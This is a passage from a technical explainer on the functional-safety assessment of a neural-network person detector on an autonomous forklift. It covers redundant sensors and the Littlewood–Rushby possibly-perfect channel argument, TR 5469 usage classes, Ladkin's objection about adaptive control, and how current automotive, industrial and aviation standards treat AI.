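Staging scenes takes less testing to find a particular dependence. If the testers suspect half-hidden people, they can stage 300 different scenes with them. In the example above, the network would miss about 30. The scanner would miss three of those 30 on average, compared with 0.3 if its miss rate were still 1%. If the testers treat two or more joint misses among the 30 as a sign of dependence, they have about an 82% chance of detecting it and a 4% chance of a false alarm.

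The testers can choose other scenes by asking what could affect both sensors. Very dark clothes may reflect too little light for either the camera or the laser scanner. Dust can cover both, and a person lying down may be partly below the scanner's beam and in a pose that was rare or absent in the network's training data. The testers can also restage every miss from earlier campaigns with the scanner switched on, and inject faults into any shared power supply or communication line. These tests can reveal a dependence, but passing them doesn't establish the 1% figure, because the staged misses may differ from those in ordinary work.

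Once the forklift is in use, its records can show where the sensors disagree, but not where both miss the same thing, since neither sensor reports anything. To detect those cases, the operator would need another source, such as an overhead camera or reports from staff.

### Limiting the network while it runs

Another option besides a second sensor is a runtime monitor, which checks the system during operation and restricts it when something looks wrong. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, covers detecting when to switch to another function, supervising the AI to keep its behaviour within safe limits, and using redundancy and diversity.

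A simple monitor could slow the forklift to a crawl whenever the image is too dark. A more complex one could compare each image with the training data and stop the forklift when the scene looks unfamiliar. To provide the same benefit as the scanner, this monitor would have to stop the forklift in 99% of the encounters in which the network misses someone. Its overall rate of warnings is a poor measure of this. It could stop the forklift for one image in 20 and still fail to stop it for the worker in grey overalls in front of a grey door, if the scene resembles many empty aisles in the training data.

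A speed limit is easier to justify because it doesn't depend on recognising an unfamiliar image. If the forklift always moves slowly enough that a collision would cause no injury, failing to detect a person is no longer a dangerous failure. But such a limit may make the forklift too slow to be useful.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2011) found a way to avoid estimating how often two channels fail together. They consider a system with a complex channel A and a very simple channel B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Developers estimate how often A fails, but for B they estimate the probability that its design contains any dangerous fault. B is "possibly perfect", meaning it has a good chance of never failing because of a design fault.

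*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains the result. If *p_A* is the probability that A fails on a demand and *p_B* is the probability that B is imperfect, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication works because whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Developers using the same methods might produce one faulty channel in every 1,000, but the one they installed was already either faulty or perfect before anyone walked into the aisle. A perfect channel works whenever A fails, and the calculation assumes that a faulty one fails every time A does. This assumption already allows for complete dependence between the failures, so nobody has to estimate how often difficult demands make both channels fail.

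The laser scanner itself can't be channel B in this argument. It misses one person in 100, so the developers know it isn't perfect. With *p_B* equal to one, the formula shows only that the forklift fails no more often than the network. The comparison between a measured distance and a threshold might be perfect, but the scanner can still miss a person whose dark clothing doesn't reflect the laser beam back.

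A gate might be more suitable if it were the only way into the forklift's aisles and a simple program cut the power whenever it opened. The program wouldn't have to recognise anyone, and engineers might be able to prove that it meets its short specification. They would still have to calculate the rate of random failures in the switch and the circuit separately, and show that nobody can get in another way.

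The values of *p_A* and *p_B* are uncertain too, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the developers misunderstood where people can walk, for example, the network's tests may be too favourable and the gate's specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such common causes and assume that both channels then fail:

P = C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here *P_A* and *P_B* are the assessor's average estimates. The chapter's example uses one in 1,000 for each and one in 100,000 for *C*, which gives about 1.1 in 100,000. The value of *C* comes from a limit on claims in the British nuclear industry. The chapter states this limit per operating hour, but the formula works per demand, so the result is only an illustration.

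If the same figures applied to the forklift, it would slightly exceed its limit, and almost all of the result would come from *C*. Cutting the probability that the gate program is imperfect to one in 10,000 would reduce the result only to about 1.01 in 100,000. Having different people check the requirements would help more.

With this argument, some of the difficulty also shifts to estimating *P_B*. To justify a value of one in 1,000, an assessor has to consider whether the proof tool contains mistakes and whether the specification is contradictory, incomplete or wrong. According to the chapter, an assessor can reach a figure of this size. No practical test could confirm it, since that would take thousands of comparable channels whose perfection was already known. But the estimate is easier to defend for a few lines of code that read a switch than for a network with millions of weights.

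Burns and Littlewood apply the idea to deadlines. Their channel A is a full control program, and engineers measure its running times. Channel B contains only the critical code, and engineers calculate an upper limit on its running time by analysing its instructions and the processor. A correct analysis covers every case, including the slowest, which measurements can miss. The calculated limit can be much longer than any measured time, so channel B has to do less work for engineers to be sure it meets its deadlines.

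They argue an assessor can treat the two estimates as independent because the engineers obtain them in such different ways. They also assume the deadlines are right. If the forklift has to brake within a fifth of a second but the requirement allows half a second, both channels can meet their deadline and the forklift can still stop too late.

### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

Adding a second channel can also change which requirements apply to the network. TR 5469 offers an example of a scheme that classifies AI by how it is used and by how well existing safety standards cover it. The usage levels are:

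| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network that decides when to brake |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that checks the camera for dirt and reports it |
| B1 | Used only in development, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function | A tool that generates the braking rule |
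| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A tool that suggests scenes for testers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect | A route planner that affects how often the forklift meets people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program that counts pallets |

In this scheme, existing standards cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The program library that does the forklift's arithmetic may be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III.

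For levels A1 to C, the scheme allows Class I under existing standards and Class II with suitable additional requirements, but it provides no method for Class III. At level D, existing standards apply to all three classes because the AI can't affect the safety function. The scheme allows learning during operation only at level D, so it would not cover a network that kept learning while controlling when the forklift brakes.

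Suppose the forklift has a different laser scanner that meets the limit of one missed person in 100,000 by itself. The network may then belong to level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but isn't critical to keeping it acceptable. If the forklift instead relies on the network to miss no more than one person in 1,000, the network remains at A1. The scheme doesn't distinguish between a network that is allowed to miss one person in 1,000 and one that is allowed to miss one in 100,000, so the developers have to calculate that difference themselves.

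### Ladkin's objection about adaptive control

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 assumes an architecture that doesn't fit every AI system. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model to make inferences, such as predictions. According to TR 5469, the algorithm usually contains little knowledge of the application's goals, so developers can often handle its integrity under IEC 61508. The forklift's network fits this description, with its weights as the model and the short program that multiplies and adds them as the algorithm.

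Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a learned controller adjusts its commands to changes in the machine or its surroundings. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network meant to let the pilot keep normal control after damage to some control surfaces. In Ladkin's diagram of such a system, sensors feed a model of the aircraft and its environment, and a learned controller uses that information to command the actuators. The controller takes the place of TR 5469's algorithm, but developers can't treat it like an ordinary software library because it contains the knowledge of what the aircraft should do, and a wrong command could cause a crash.

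Ladkin's objection is weaker where he calls the difference between a prediction and a command irreconcilable, because TR 5469 gives a prediction only as an example of an output, and he acknowledges that he did not examine other outputs. He also says that the document defines neither "model" nor "algorithm", but the published text does define "AI model", though not "algorithm". His main point still holds, because a controller that decides what the machine does differs from a library that only carries out calculations. TR 5469's restriction on learning during operation also excludes many adaptive controllers.

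Testing would be different if the forklift had a learned controller that set the brake pressure many times a second. Each command would change the forklift's speed and therefore the next image. Testers couldn't evaluate the controller on stored images one by one, because the recordings would show what happened after different commands. They would need to run complete encounters in a simulator or on a track. Ladkin concludes that any safety function for such a controller has to sit between the controller and the actuators, where it can block a dangerous command.

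Ladkin proposes describing a model by whether its domain is precise or vague, whether its answers are accurate, and whether it can give a chain of reasoning for them. The question "Is there a person in the aisle?" is vague because people may disagree about someone partly behind a shelf. A network can still answer such questions accurately, and Ladkin suggests assessing its accuracy by experience, expert judgement and outcomes. He leaves open how to turn these properties into a measure of risk.

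### What current standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with failures of a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers danger that arises when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a camera system can't recognise pedestrians in fog. Manufacturers who follow it look for known and unknown dangerous scenarios, and set and justify their own validation targets. The mileage calculations for automated cars are one way to choose a target, but the standard sets no limits for all cars equivalent to the SIL limits.

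ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in late 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. According to *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), in the trade publication Embedded Computing Design, it supplements ISO 26262. Developers have to define the operational design domain, show that the vehicle enforces that domain's boundaries while driving, and document the origin and quality of the training data. They also need evidence of safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions. The article mentions no required failure rate or percentage of test coverage. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals registered on 10 February 2026 for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements.

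**Industrial machinery.** The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. IEC has scheduled voting on the third edition of Part 1 to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a 2025 draft applies to Class I software, and to Class II software together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Developers can apply a SIL to hardware that runs software of any of the three classes, so the forklift's processor could have a SIL even if its network were Class III. The final text may differ.

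According to IEC, the new Part 3, which covers software, adds requirements for regression testing, meaning repeated tests after a change. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability its developers have achieved. Systematic capability grades the confidence that an element is sufficiently free of systematic faults, and has no associated failure rate. IEC also lists new requirements in Part 2 on common-cause hardware failures, which would matter if the forklift had both a network and a scanner.

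TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469 and has three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements that developers use with the functional safety standard for their field. Part 2 provides guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The stated scopes of Parts 1 and 2 cover methods, processes and architectures, but include no failure rate or level of test coverage.

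**Aviation.** The engineering association SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard for machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025 and describes it as a process standard for development and certification. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, whereas a 2025 EUROCAE project page gave 31 December 2026. These descriptions mention no numerical limit on a network's errors.

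The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also managed research, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, into the evidence applicants could provide. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The partners looked for concrete ways to meet EASA's objectives for "learning assurance", which cover how developers prepare data, and how they train and check a model. The report is research and does not set certification requirements.

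The documents differ in what they specify:

| Document | Numerical failure target | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer chooses and justifies it | Manufacturer justifies it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None mentioned in the trade account | A representative range of conditions |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Limits for each SIL | Graded recommendations for program code |
| TR 5469 | None | Three suggested levels for data |
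| TS 22440 | None mentioned in the stated scopes | None mentioned in the stated scopes |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | None mentioned in the published descriptions | None mentioned in the published descriptions |

For the forklift, the only fixed number is the 1,000 FIT limit from IEC 61508, which applies to the complete stop function. An assessor can already judge the network's tests using TR 5469's guidance and its four data criteria. But the developers have to justify in their safety case how they convert the test results into a share of that limit, including any reduction they claim for the laser scanner.
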